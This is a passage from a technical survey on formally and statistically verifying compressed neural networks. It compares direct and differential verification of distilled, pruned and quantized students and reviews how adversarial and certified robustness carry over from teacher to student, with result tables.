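This method needs no Lipschitz constant for the student, and the number of simulated runs it requires does not depend on how many variables describe the state. It can therefore handle systems where a grid of training points would be too large to be practical. But the result covers only most starting states, while a safety property must hold for all of them. The student passed even though about 45 of the simulated runs exceeded the error limit. Those runs were not necessarily unsafe, but the guarantee does not apply to them. Like any bound from random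 tests, the result also holds only while the starting states follow the same distribution as in the simulations.

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) extended the test to a robot arm whose real motion differs from its model. The controller tolerates disturbance up to a limit. The researchers subtract the disturbance that model error can cause, and the student's error must stay within what remains, so a more accurate model allows a less accurate student. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) also uses Hoeffding's inequality to validate its student statistically.

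### Training a less steep student

Two earlier projects lowered the student's Lipschitz constant to make the student itself easier to verify. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, distilled a network that steers a simulated car around an obstacle to a target area. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so distillation did not compress the network.

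The training method tries to keep both the student's error against the teacher and its Lipschitz constant small. It compares the directions in which each objective would change the student's weights, rather than adding the objectives in fixed proportions. If the directions broadly agree, it moves the weights in the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, it follows the direction that reduces the error, minus the part that would affect the Lipschitz constant. Once the error is below a chosen tolerance, it gives priority to reducing the constant.

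The verifier ReachNN then tried to prove that the car reaches the target within 40 steps without hitting anything. The constants in the table are upper bounds calculated from the weights.

| Network | Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 244.3 | Undecided, failed at step 15 | 13 hours |
| Student | 100.0 | Undecided, failed at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Student | 13.1 | Proved | 1.3 hours |

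All three networks appeared safe in simulation, so the difference lay in how fast the verifier's overestimate of the reachable positions grew. The student with the smallest constant turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle, but it was the only one proved safe. A second verifier, Verisig, could not determine whether the property held for a similar network, even after distillation had cut that network's constant from 348.6 to 17.1.

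*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used a teacher that blends two controllers, with weights that vary by state. During distillation, the student's input was often shifted in the direction that most increased the student's error, while the target remained the teacher's action for the original state. This pushes the student to give similar outputs for neighbouring states. The training also penalised large values of the student network's weights. The table compares the resulting students with students from ordinary distillation. The last two columns give the share of runs that stayed safe while an attacker distorted the measured state.

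| System | Constant, ordinary | Constant, Cocktail | Safe under attack, ordinary | Safe under attack, Cocktail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 20.5 | 7.6 | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 12.1 | 7.1 | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 126.1 | 72.5 | 92.2% | 96.0% |

For the oscillator, computing a set of states that the system can never leave took about 11 hours with the ordinary student and 32 minutes with the smoother one. For the three-variable system, the verifier crashed with a segmentation fault after 12 steps on the ordinary student. It proved the smoother one safe over 15 steps within minutes. The safety rates under attack are estimates from simulations of 500 random starting states, not proofs.

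Lowering the student's constant helps less when the aim is to reuse the teacher's proof, because the coverage formula also includes the teacher's constant. With Fan and colleagues' figures, cutting the student's constant from 244.3 to 13.1 lowers the sum of the two from 488.6 to 257.4, so the permitted distance δ less than doubles. A student much less steep than its teacher may also be unable to copy it. If the teacher's output changes by 1 between two training points that lie 0.1 apart, the output of a student with a constant of 6 can change by at most 0.6. The student's errors at the two points must add up to at least 0.4, so the error at one of them is at least 0.2, however long the student trains.

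## How is a compressed network checked, directly or against the original?

A developer can run a verifier on the finished student and ignore the teacher, or prove that the two networks' outputs are close enough for the teacher's proof to hold for the student too. Direct verification is simpler and can succeed even when the teacher is too large to verify.

### Verifying the student on its own

Shriver and colleagues distilled the DAVE-2 steering network with R4V, a program that removes or shrinks the layers a developer lists and trains the smaller network on the original's outputs. They wrote ten rules, each requiring the steering angle for one road image to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one if no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness levels. They wanted the smaller network to have a mean squared error below 0.01 against the original, and they wanted an answer on every rule within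 three hours.

The table shows some of the students they tried. Convolutional layers scan the image for small patterns, and fully connected layers combine the results.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Error | Result for the ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 82,669 | 0 | 10 undecided |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 undecided, 1 timed out |
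| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved |

The best student has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original, yet the verifier proved all ten rules for it, taking just under three hours per rule. This student was also easier to verify than the one with 77,933 neurons, so neuron count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

The last row shows that a proof can mean little when the rules are weak. This student, with 11 neurons, had the same error of 0.062 as the 161-neuron student described earlier. That would make sense if each gave nearly the same angle for every image. Such a network could not drive, but it would pass all ten rules as long as the road in the ten images was fairly straight.

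R4V can also remove parts that a verifier doesn't support. DroNet, a drone-steering network with more than 475,000 neurons, contains residual blocks, in which a shortcut carries values around some of the layers. The verifier ERAN could not process these blocks. After DroNet was distilled into a simpler student, ERAN took about ten minutes to check each of 20 rules, and Shriver and colleagues count 8 as proved and 12 as violated. Some of the 12 may be undecided, because for steering angles the researchers compared ERAN's computed limits with the permitted range, and such limits can be too wide. Another verifier, Planet, settled none of the 20 rules on the original network within a day each. It settled only 3 on a student that takes 10-by-10-pixel images.

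### Reusing the teacher's proof

If the compressed network is a pruned or quantized copy of the teacher, a developer who has already verified the teacher may be able to reuse part of the proof. Many proofs use a set T of possible values at a hidden layer. They show that every input in the region X produces values in T, and that every point in T leads to a permitted output. A verifier can check both statements with the copy's weights, which is often quicker than finding a suitable T from scratch. If compression changed only the layers before T, the second statement still holds without a new check.

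This shortcut rarely works for a distilled student. Its hidden layers usually don't correspond to the teacher's, so T has no meaning for it.

### What counts as agreement

Direct verification requires a written rule. Writing down everything that a network should do is difficult, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, whereas agreement with an existing network is easy to define. Researchers mostly use two definitions. Two networks t and s are ε-equivalent on a region X if

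‖t(x) − s(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

They are top-1 equivalent if they give the highest score to the same class at every x in X.

Neither definition implies the other. If the teacher's scores are 1.00 and 0.99 and the student's are 0.99 and 1.00, their scores are within 0.02 of each other, but the networks choose different classes. If one network's scores are 5 and 0 and the other's are 100 and 0, they choose the same class, but their scores differ by 95. For a controller, ε-equivalence is the natural choice. If the teacher satisfies a safety property with enough margin relative to ε, the student satisfies it too.

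Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence. Comparing two networks is therefore about as hard, in the worst case, as verifying one.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The obvious way to bound the difference is to compute each network's output range and subtract. This works badly because it forgets that both networks receive the same input. Suppose that a teacher with one input between −1 and 1 is

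t(x) = 3.1 · r(2.1x)

where r is the ReLU function, and that rounding the weights to whole numbers gives the copy

s(x) = 3 · r(2x)

The teacher's output t lies in [0, 6.51] and the copy's output s lies in [0, 6]. Subtracting the ranges puts s − t in [−6.51, 6]. To reach either end, one network would have to receive x = 1 while the other received zero or a negative number. When both receive the same input, their outputs never differ by more than 0.51.

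Differential verification goes through both networks together and bounds the difference at every neuron. If h and h′ are the values of a neuron in the teacher and the copy, and w and w′ are the weights on the next connection, then

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first part is the difference so far, multiplied by the copy's weight. The second is the new difference that comes from the change in the weight. In the example:

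1. Before the ReLU, the difference is 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1].
2. A ReLU never makes the gap between two numbers larger, so the difference stays in [−0.1, 0.1].
3. At the output, it lies in 3 · [−0.1, 0.1] + (−0.1) · [0, 2.1] = [−0.51, 0.3].

The result already gives the correct maximum of 0.51. Splitting the input range at zero makes the bounds exact, because both ReLUs are inactive on one side and active on the other.

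Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this method in *ReluDiff*. They first compared a network with itself, and ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the difference between the two copies' outputs was below any ε they chose. Two verifiers designed for single networks could not prove this, even when the researchers joined the copies into one network that outputs the difference. One ran for several hours without an answer, and the other was too imprecise to find one however long it ran.

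Paulsen and colleagues then cut the weights of 49 networks from 32 to 16 bits. They posed 842 problems, each of which was to determine whether this could change an output score by ε or more within some input region. ReluDiff solved 745 of them, and the next best tool solved 413. When the first bounds are too loose, ReluDiff splits the region along the input that most affects the difference. For one of the aircraft rules, it had to check about 66,000 pieces, compared with more than 66 million for the older verifier ReluVal.

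The largest network in these tests classifies handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, with about 4 million weights in total. ReluDiff solved only 22 of 100 problems for this network when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels.

ReluDiff loses precision when a ReLU may be either active or inactive. It then often replaces the formula for the difference with fixed lower and upper bounds, and later layers magnify the error. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) instead keeps bounds that vary with the input. It also represents some hidden neurons' differences as extra variables, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. In a worked example, subtracting the two networks' output ranges gives bounds of [−21.83, 21.12] on the difference, ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56] and NeuroDiff gives [−1.65, 1.18].

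This precision matters for the aircraft networks, whose scores in these tests run from −0.5 to 0.5. With ε = 0.05, two advisories could swap places wherever their scores are less than 0.1 apart, as the best two often are. With ε = 0.01, NeuroDiff solved 138 of 143 aircraft problems, and an improved version of ReluDiff solved 91. On the large digit network, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels per pixel.

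### Why a distilled student is harder to compare

Differential verification needs pairs of matching neurons with nearly equal weights. A quantized network has these pairs, and so does a pruned network once the developer puts the deleted weights or neurons back as zeros. A distilled student with fewer layers has no such pairs.

Sharing an architecture isn't enough either. Swapping two hidden neurons and their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged but can make its weights look very different. When a student is trained from random weights, nothing pushes its neurons into the teacher's order. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues found that cutting the weights of aircraft networks to 16 bits changed them by 0.00009 on average, while retraining changed them by 0.48. ReluDiff quickly proved the 16-bit copies equivalent, but it could not prove ε-equivalence for the retrained networks at ε =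 0.05 or below.

Mixed-integer programming is one of two other methods that don't depend on matching neurons. It represents both networks as one set of equations, in which each ReLU has a variable that equals 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 otherwise. A solver then looks for the input on which the two networks' outputs differ most.

Path enumeration sends the whole input region through the teacher, cutting it wherever a ReLU changes state, and then does the same to each piece with the student. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so the largest difference between their outputs is easy to compute. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so Teuber and colleagues approximate some ReLUs instead of cutting, and cut exactly only when the approximation is too coarse for a proof. Together with a few other improvements, this reduced the total time for their nine test problems from about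 15 hours to 26 minutes.

Both methods can handle distilled students. The table gives the time in seconds, with a limit of three hours. The digit networks take images of only 8 by 8 pixels as input.

| Comparison | Path enumeration | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft network 1 and its smaller student, ε = 0.05 | 85 | Timed out |
| Aircraft network 2 and its smaller student, ε = 0.05 | 109 | 320 |
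| Larger digit network, ε = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Smallest digit network, top-1 | 14 | 4 |
| Largest digit network, top-1 | 707 | 386 |

Path enumeration did better on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. Mixed-integer programming was faster on four of the five problems for the digit networks, which have 64 inputs. The proofs cover only selected regions where the researchers expected the networks to agree. The second aircraft student also failed a stricter test with ε = 0.005.

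### Using the worst-case error to guide distillation

Xiang and Shao call two networks approximately bisimilar when their outputs stay within a known distance of each other. They find that distance by merging the networks into one and bounding the difference between their outputs.

A developer can use the computed distance to decide when distillation is finished. If the distance is larger than the teacher's margin allows, the student needs more training or more neurons.

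The comparison can also supply new training data, because the developer can train the student on the teacher's outputs at inputs where the two disagree. This repeats the counterexample loop, with agreement between the networks as the rule, and it too may never end. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues built 900 small regions around inputs on which two networks were known to disagree. Path enumeration found a disagreement in 890 of them within two minutes each, while mixed-integer programming found one in at most 315.

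### Agreement where the teacher is confident

Top-1 equivalence almost never holds over a large region. Any compression moves the border between two classes at least slightly, and the networks disagree on inputs between the old and new borders. Teuber and colleagues (2024) explain that differential verification doesn't help here because the teacher has no margin at the border, so even a tight bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs can't prove that they choose the same class. In the paper's tests, tracking this difference only slowed the proofs down.

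They propose a weaker requirement. The student must choose the teacher's class wherever the teacher gives that class a probability of at least c, where c is 0.5 or more. By the softmax formula, the teacher's top logit is then ahead of every other logit by at least

ln(c / (1 − c))

At a confidence threshold of c = 0.9, the teacher's top logit leads every other by at least about 2.2, so a student whose logits all stay within 1.1 of the teacher's must choose the same class. A bound on the difference between the networks is useful again because the threshold guarantees a margin that inputs near the decision border lack.

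Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. They compared each original with pruned and retrained versions, over boxes covering much of the input space rather than small changes to single examples. Their program, VeryDiff, completed 77 proofs, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN completed 18 on the joined networks. On the problems both solved, α,β-CROWN's median time was 324 times as long.

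Some of these proofs cover very little. For three networks, both programs succeeded only at c = 0.9999999, a confidence the teacher may seldom reach. The requirement is also easy to meet when the teacher has low confidence. One of Awal and colleagues' code models never reached 80% confidence in a test, so any student would have met the requirement there at c = 0.8. An overconfident teacher makes the requirement harder to meet, because the student must copy the teacher's mistakes too. The requirement is therefore most useful when the teacher's probabilities match how often it is right.

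VeryDiff also outperformed earlier tools at proving ordinary ε-equivalence. On pruned digit networks, it completed 352 proofs, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN and none for the path-enumeration program from 2021. That program works with different architectures but seems to perform poorly on images of normal size.

### Agreement on most inputs

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. The two networks must stay within ε of each other on at least a share γ of a region, such as 99.99%. Li, Song and Li consider it often too strict to reject an efficient network because of a few extremely rare inputs.

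SimCert first bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs above and below by linear functions of the input, much as NeuroDiff does. It then uses a probability inequality to calculate how often those linear functions stay between −ε and ε when inputs are spread evenly over the region. An earlier method, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how far a quantity can range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account, and the variance is small here because the two networks are so similar. The calculation involves no sampling, so the 99.99% is a proved share of the region, not an estimate from tests.

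The inequality can still give a much weaker guarantee than the bounds support. In one of the paper's examples, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between the lines 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. For ε = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement on 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's on 23.6%. But the upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so the lines themselves guarantee agreement on 78% of inputs.

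Li and colleagues tested SimCert on an image network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, after deleting between 1% and 15% of the network. They let the brightness of 30 random pixels vary and looked for the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the original and compressed networks still agreed.

| Share deleted | ε | Proved for all inputs | Proved for 99.99%, PROVEN | Proved for 99.99%, SimCert |
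|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Exempting 0.01% of the inputs from the guarantee enlarges the permitted change by only 9% to 20%, and the exempt inputs may be concentrated in the situation that a safety property covers. If a controller runs once a second and its inputs are spread evenly, 0.01% is about one decision every three hours.

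### From the student back to the teacher

The image network in these tests has roughly 20 million weights, but the pruning was mild and most of each image stayed fixed. For distilled students with a different architecture from the teacher's, the proofs of agreement cover only the aircraft networks, whose teacher has 300 ReLUs, and the 8-by-8-pixel digit networks. Direct verification covered a larger student, the DAVE-2 network with 81,405 neurons. Li and colleagues leave distillation and transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to future work.

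When the teacher is too large for any of these methods, a developer can verify a small student and use samples to check how far the result carries over to the teacher. Suppose a verifier proves that the student obeys a rule with a margin of 0.1 throughout a region. The developer then runs both networks on 30,000 random inputs from the region, and their outputs always differ by less than 0.1. The developer can be 95% confident that the teacher breaks the rule on less than 0.01% of such inputs.

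For a rule about a single output, checking the student instead of the teacher gains nothing, because the developer could test the teacher on the same 30,000 inputs and reach the same conclusion. A student is more useful when the property is hard to test directly. Indri and colleagues (2024) verify the robustness of a small student and work out how many samples the distillation needs before the result probably applies to the teacher. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) deals with controllers that steer from camera images and so have far too many inputs for a closed-loop proof. The researchers distil such a controller into several small ones with only a few inputs, prove which states the system can reach with them, and enlarge those sets of states by a statistical estimate of the error.

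Neither approach gives a proof about the teacher that covers every input. A student tends to smooth over a narrow spike in its teacher's output, as in the experiments by Berner and colleagues. The student would then pass verification, and the random samples could also miss the spike.

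## Can a student inherit robustness to small input changes?

Researchers have tested robustness more often than any other safety property in distillation. Most tests use image classifiers and let each colour value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to ε. When ε is 8/255, each value can change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, which people barely notice.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a program has searched for a harmful change. The usual program is AutoAttack, which tries several kinds of attack on each image. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly whatever the permitted change. The true figure lies between the two:

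certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

### What ordinary distillation preserves

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a teacher robust. Before every update, it alters each training image slightly so that the model's loss on it is high. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested how much of this robustness a student inherits. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave student and teacher the same architecture. The table gives percentages of test images.

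| Network | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Under attack | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 42.5 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 89.9 | 30.7 | 81.3 | 0.5 |
| Student, adversarial distillation | 88.6 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 41.6 |

With ordinary distillation, the student became slightly more accurate than its teacher but kept little or none of the teacher's robustness. The two networks were the same size, so lack of capacity can't be the cause. The distillation loss compared their outputs only on unaltered images, so it didn't limit how quickly the student's output could change when those images were slightly altered.

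Researchers once hoped that distillation alone would make networks robust. It made the first gradient-based attacks less effective, but Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that it could not stop. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reviews this history and cites later work that found that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation can pass it on to a student efficiently.

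### Comparing the networks where they differ most

Adversarial distillation compares student and teacher on altered images. For each training image x, an inner search looks for a change δ, no larger than ε, that pushes the student's output away from its target. An outer step then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the gap at x + δ. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent. The gap is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities,

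KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when they are equal. Goldblum and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 as adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Zi and colleagues followed in 2021 with RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft targets in the search as well. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, set out the main terms side by side. Here T and S are the probabilities from teacher and student, and H(y, S) is the cross-entropy with the true label.

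| Method | The search maximises | Training minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD (2020) | H(y, S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) |
| RSLAD (2021) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) |
| AdaAD (2023) | KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)) | KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)) |

ARD and RSLAD train the student to give the same answer on an altered image that the teacher gives on the original. AdaAD also runs the teacher on the altered image, which takes more computation but measures how much the two models disagree on that image.

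Soft targets also give the student a finite logit gap to aim for. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student matches it best when its "cat" logit exceeds its "dog" logit by ln 8, or about 2.1. Adversarial training on true labels has no finite optimum, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

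By the usual margin condition, the student is correct at x + δ if each of its logits there is within half the teacher's margin of the teacher's logit at x. Robustness requires the student to be correct for every permitted δ, but training enforces the condition only at the δ that the search found.

### The best recent results

In October 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, compared the main methods with one teacher and two small students. Their own method, CGARD, searches for two altered versions of each image at once. One is hard for the student. On the other, the teacher must be at least as confident in the true class as on the original image. The student's output on the hard version then has to match the teacher's outputs on both versions:

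L = 0.3 · KL(T(x_easy) ‖ S(x_hard)) + 0.7 · KL(T(x_hard) ‖ S(x_hard))

The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, under attack | MobileNetV2, accuracy | MobileNetV2, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, no teacher | 82.5 | 48.0 | 80.0 | 45.1 |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.4 | 50.0 | 80.1 | 47.1 |
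| ARD | 83.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 48.7 |
| RSLAD | 83.0 | 51.5 | 83.1 | 50.3 |
| AdaAD | 84.3 | 52.0 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| CGARD | 83.0 | 52.5 | 82.2 | 50.9 |

The teacher, a much larger network, reached 84.8% accuracy and 54.3% under attack. Li and colleagues had trained it with squeeze training, an improved form of adversarial training, so the fairest baseline is a small network trained the same way without a teacher. Compared with that baseline, ARD gained nothing on ResNet-18, while CGARD gained 2.5 points, a little over half the gap between the baseline and the teacher. On CIFAR-100, CGARD raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 28.5%, close to the teacher's 29.2%.

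Distillation therefore preserves most of a teacher's measured robustness in a smaller network, though the small network could have learned much of it without a teacher. An attacker can still fool the best of these students on nearly half of the test images.

*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the student to improve the teacher. It distils a student, freezes it and fine-tunes the teacher on the student's predictions, concentrating on altered images where the two disagree. The improved teacher then resumes training the same student. The paper reports better robustness in most of its tests. The teacher could learn the student's errors this way, so the method shifts each image slightly to lower the student's loss on the true label before using the student's prediction.

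### Why the most robust teacher can be a poor choice

Lee and Chung distilled 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, into the same ResNet-18 student with six methods. The most robust teacher had 73.7% accuracy under attack, but its students averaged 43.2%. Students of a teacher with 56.9% accuracy averaged 51.9%. Training the student with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that needs no teacher, gave 46.5%, so distilling from the most robust teacher was worse on average than using no teacher.

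The size gap between teacher and student doesn't explain these results. A teacher with 267 million weights produced students that scored 50.2%, while a teacher with the same architecture as the student produced students that scored 45.4%. The unhelpful teachers were very confident, even on images altered to fool the student. Their students also overfitted, with accuracy under attack continuing to rise on the training images while it fell on the test images.

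Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. The count, out of 50,000 images, was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large residual network. A large teacher can classify some of these images using features that the small student can't represent. If the teacher is confident about them, the student can match it only by memorising accidental details of each image, and an attacker can exploit those details in other images.

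They prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer student that cannot detect one useful feature. They also test it on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Students of a confident teacher got steadily worse on test images, while students of an uncertain teacher stayed stable. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 40.7% accuracy under attack with a confident teacher and 50.6% with an uncertain one.

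A developer can use this to choose a teacher by training one small network adversarially, collecting the training images on which it fails, and preferring teachers that are unsure about those images under attack. If the teacher is fixed, the developer can instead give less weight to training images on which the teacher stays confident under attack. Using the most robust of the 15 teachers, the ResNet-18 student reached 50.3% with this weighting, compared with 44.9% for the best older method. The same weighting with a less robust but less confident teacher gave 52.7%.

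Here, the student receives a clear signal but has no sound way to follow it. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the teacher was overconfident and its outputs added little to the labels.

### Robust in tests but not provably

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a verifier for up to ten minutes per image on adversarially trained teachers and on students trained to be certifiable. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

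| Data and ε | Teacher, under attack | Teacher, certified | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3 | 1.2 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 5.6 |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, which is why one of them exceeds the accuracy under attack on the full test set. This sample can be misleading. On ImageNet64, certified accuracy is 5.6% on the sample but about 14% on the full test set. But the contrast on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be due to sampling. The first teacher's true robustness could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%, while the student's is known to within a few points.

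A verifier may fail to prove that an adversarially trained network is robust, even if the network is as robust as it appears. As in the earlier two-ReLU example, interval bounds can miss cancellation between large terms. Adversarial training does not penalize such terms, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs for individual images. Linear bounds can also be too loose in a large network with many undecided ReLUs, and the verifier may run out of time before it has split enough cases.

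Certified training builds such bounds into the loss. Let m_j be the amount by which the student's logit for the correct class exceeds its logit for class j, and let m̲_j be the lower limit that interval bound propagation guarantees for every permitted change. The certified loss is

L_cert = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m̲_j))

with the sum over the wrong classes. Networks trained only on this loss are easy to verify but inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the figures are 67.5% accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy. Tighter bounds might seem to be the remedy, but in practice they have given worse results, because they make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. The best methods instead combine loose interval bounds with adversarial training.

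### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

De Palma adds a teacher to CC-IBP, one of these combined methods. CC-IBP mixes the lead measured under attack with its guaranteed lower limit and computes the cross-entropy loss from the result:

m_j(α) = (1 − α) · m_j(x_adv) + α · m̲_j

L_CC-IBP = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j(α)))

x_adv is the image found by an attack on the student. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure certified training. If the lead is 2 under attack and the guaranteed limit is −10, then α = 0.1 gives 0.8.

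CC-Dist adds a second term that compares features, the values that enter the network's last layer. Let h_i be the student's i-th feature, with h̲_i and h̄_i as its interval bounds over all permitted changes, and let h_i^T be the teacher's feature on the unaltered image. The method narrows the interval in the same proportion and penalises whichever end is farther from the teacher:

low_i = (1 − α) · h_i(x_adv) + α · h̲_i

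high_i = (1 − α) · h_i(x_adv) + α · h̄_i

R = Σ_i max{ (low_i − h_i^T)², (high_i − h_i^T)² }

L_CC-Dist = L_CC-IBP + β · R

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's is 1.2 under attack, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 2.2. With α = 0.1, the narrowed interval runs from 1.10 to 1.30. The farther end is 0.30 from the teacher's value, so this feature adds 0.09 to R.

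At α = 1, R is a guaranteed upper bound on the squared distance between the teacher's features at x and the student's features anywhere in the ball. At lower values of α, R is a compromise that provides no guarantee, so a verifier must still check the student after training.

### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues use a simpler loss, called AD-CERT:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(T(x) ‖ S(x_adv)) + α · L_cert

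The first term is the outer step of ARD and RSLAD, and the second is the certified loss, which does not use the teacher. The closest method without a teacher is MTL-IBP, which has the same form but uses the true label in the first term. The best α depends strongly on the task. For CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues chose 0.5 with ε = 8/255 and 0.01 with ε = 2/255. For TinyImageNet, they chose 0.005.

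The table shows standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and certified accuracy, first without the teacher and then with it. The CC-Dist rows compare CC-Dist with CC-IBP over six training runs each, and the AD-CERT rows compare AD-CERT with published results for MTL-IBP.

| Data and ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.18 → 99.25 | 98.37 → 98.53 |
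| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.74 → 98.85 | 93.90 → 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 79.83 → 81.59 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 78.82 → 79.21 | 64.41 → 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.13 → 55.18 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 54.28 → 53.69 | 35.41 → 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 41.31 → 43.86 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 35.97 → 40.06 | 27.73 → 28.19 |
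| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 26.41 → 28.62 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

The teacher raised certified accuracy every time, but never by more than 1.2 points. CC-Dist's gains in standard accuracy were larger. De Palma also added teachers to three other certified methods and found a similar pattern, with clear gains in standard accuracy for small changes but no significant gains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

AD-CERT's 4.1-point gain in standard accuracy on TinyImageNet probably overstates the teacher's effect. In De Palma's own runs, MTL-IBP without a teacher reached 41.2% standard accuracy and 26.4% certified accuracy on that dataset. The published MTL-IBP result reflected a different trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

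### How much does the teacher contribute?

In Melis and colleagues' tests, adversarial distillation without the certified term preserved nearly all of the teacher's accuracy under attack. They don't report certified accuracy for those students. They put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence, because if the true rate were 17.4%, as for De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher, the chance of ten failures would still be about 15%.

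With the certified term, the CIFAR-10 student had a certified accuracy of 65.1% at ε = 2/255. Its standard accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 88.6% for pure distillation, and its accuracy under attack was 68.4%, compared with 73.6%. At 8/255, the drop in standard accuracy was larger, from 77.1% to 53.7%. The interval bounds therefore make the robustness provable, and the teacher recovers a little of the accuracy lost by using them.

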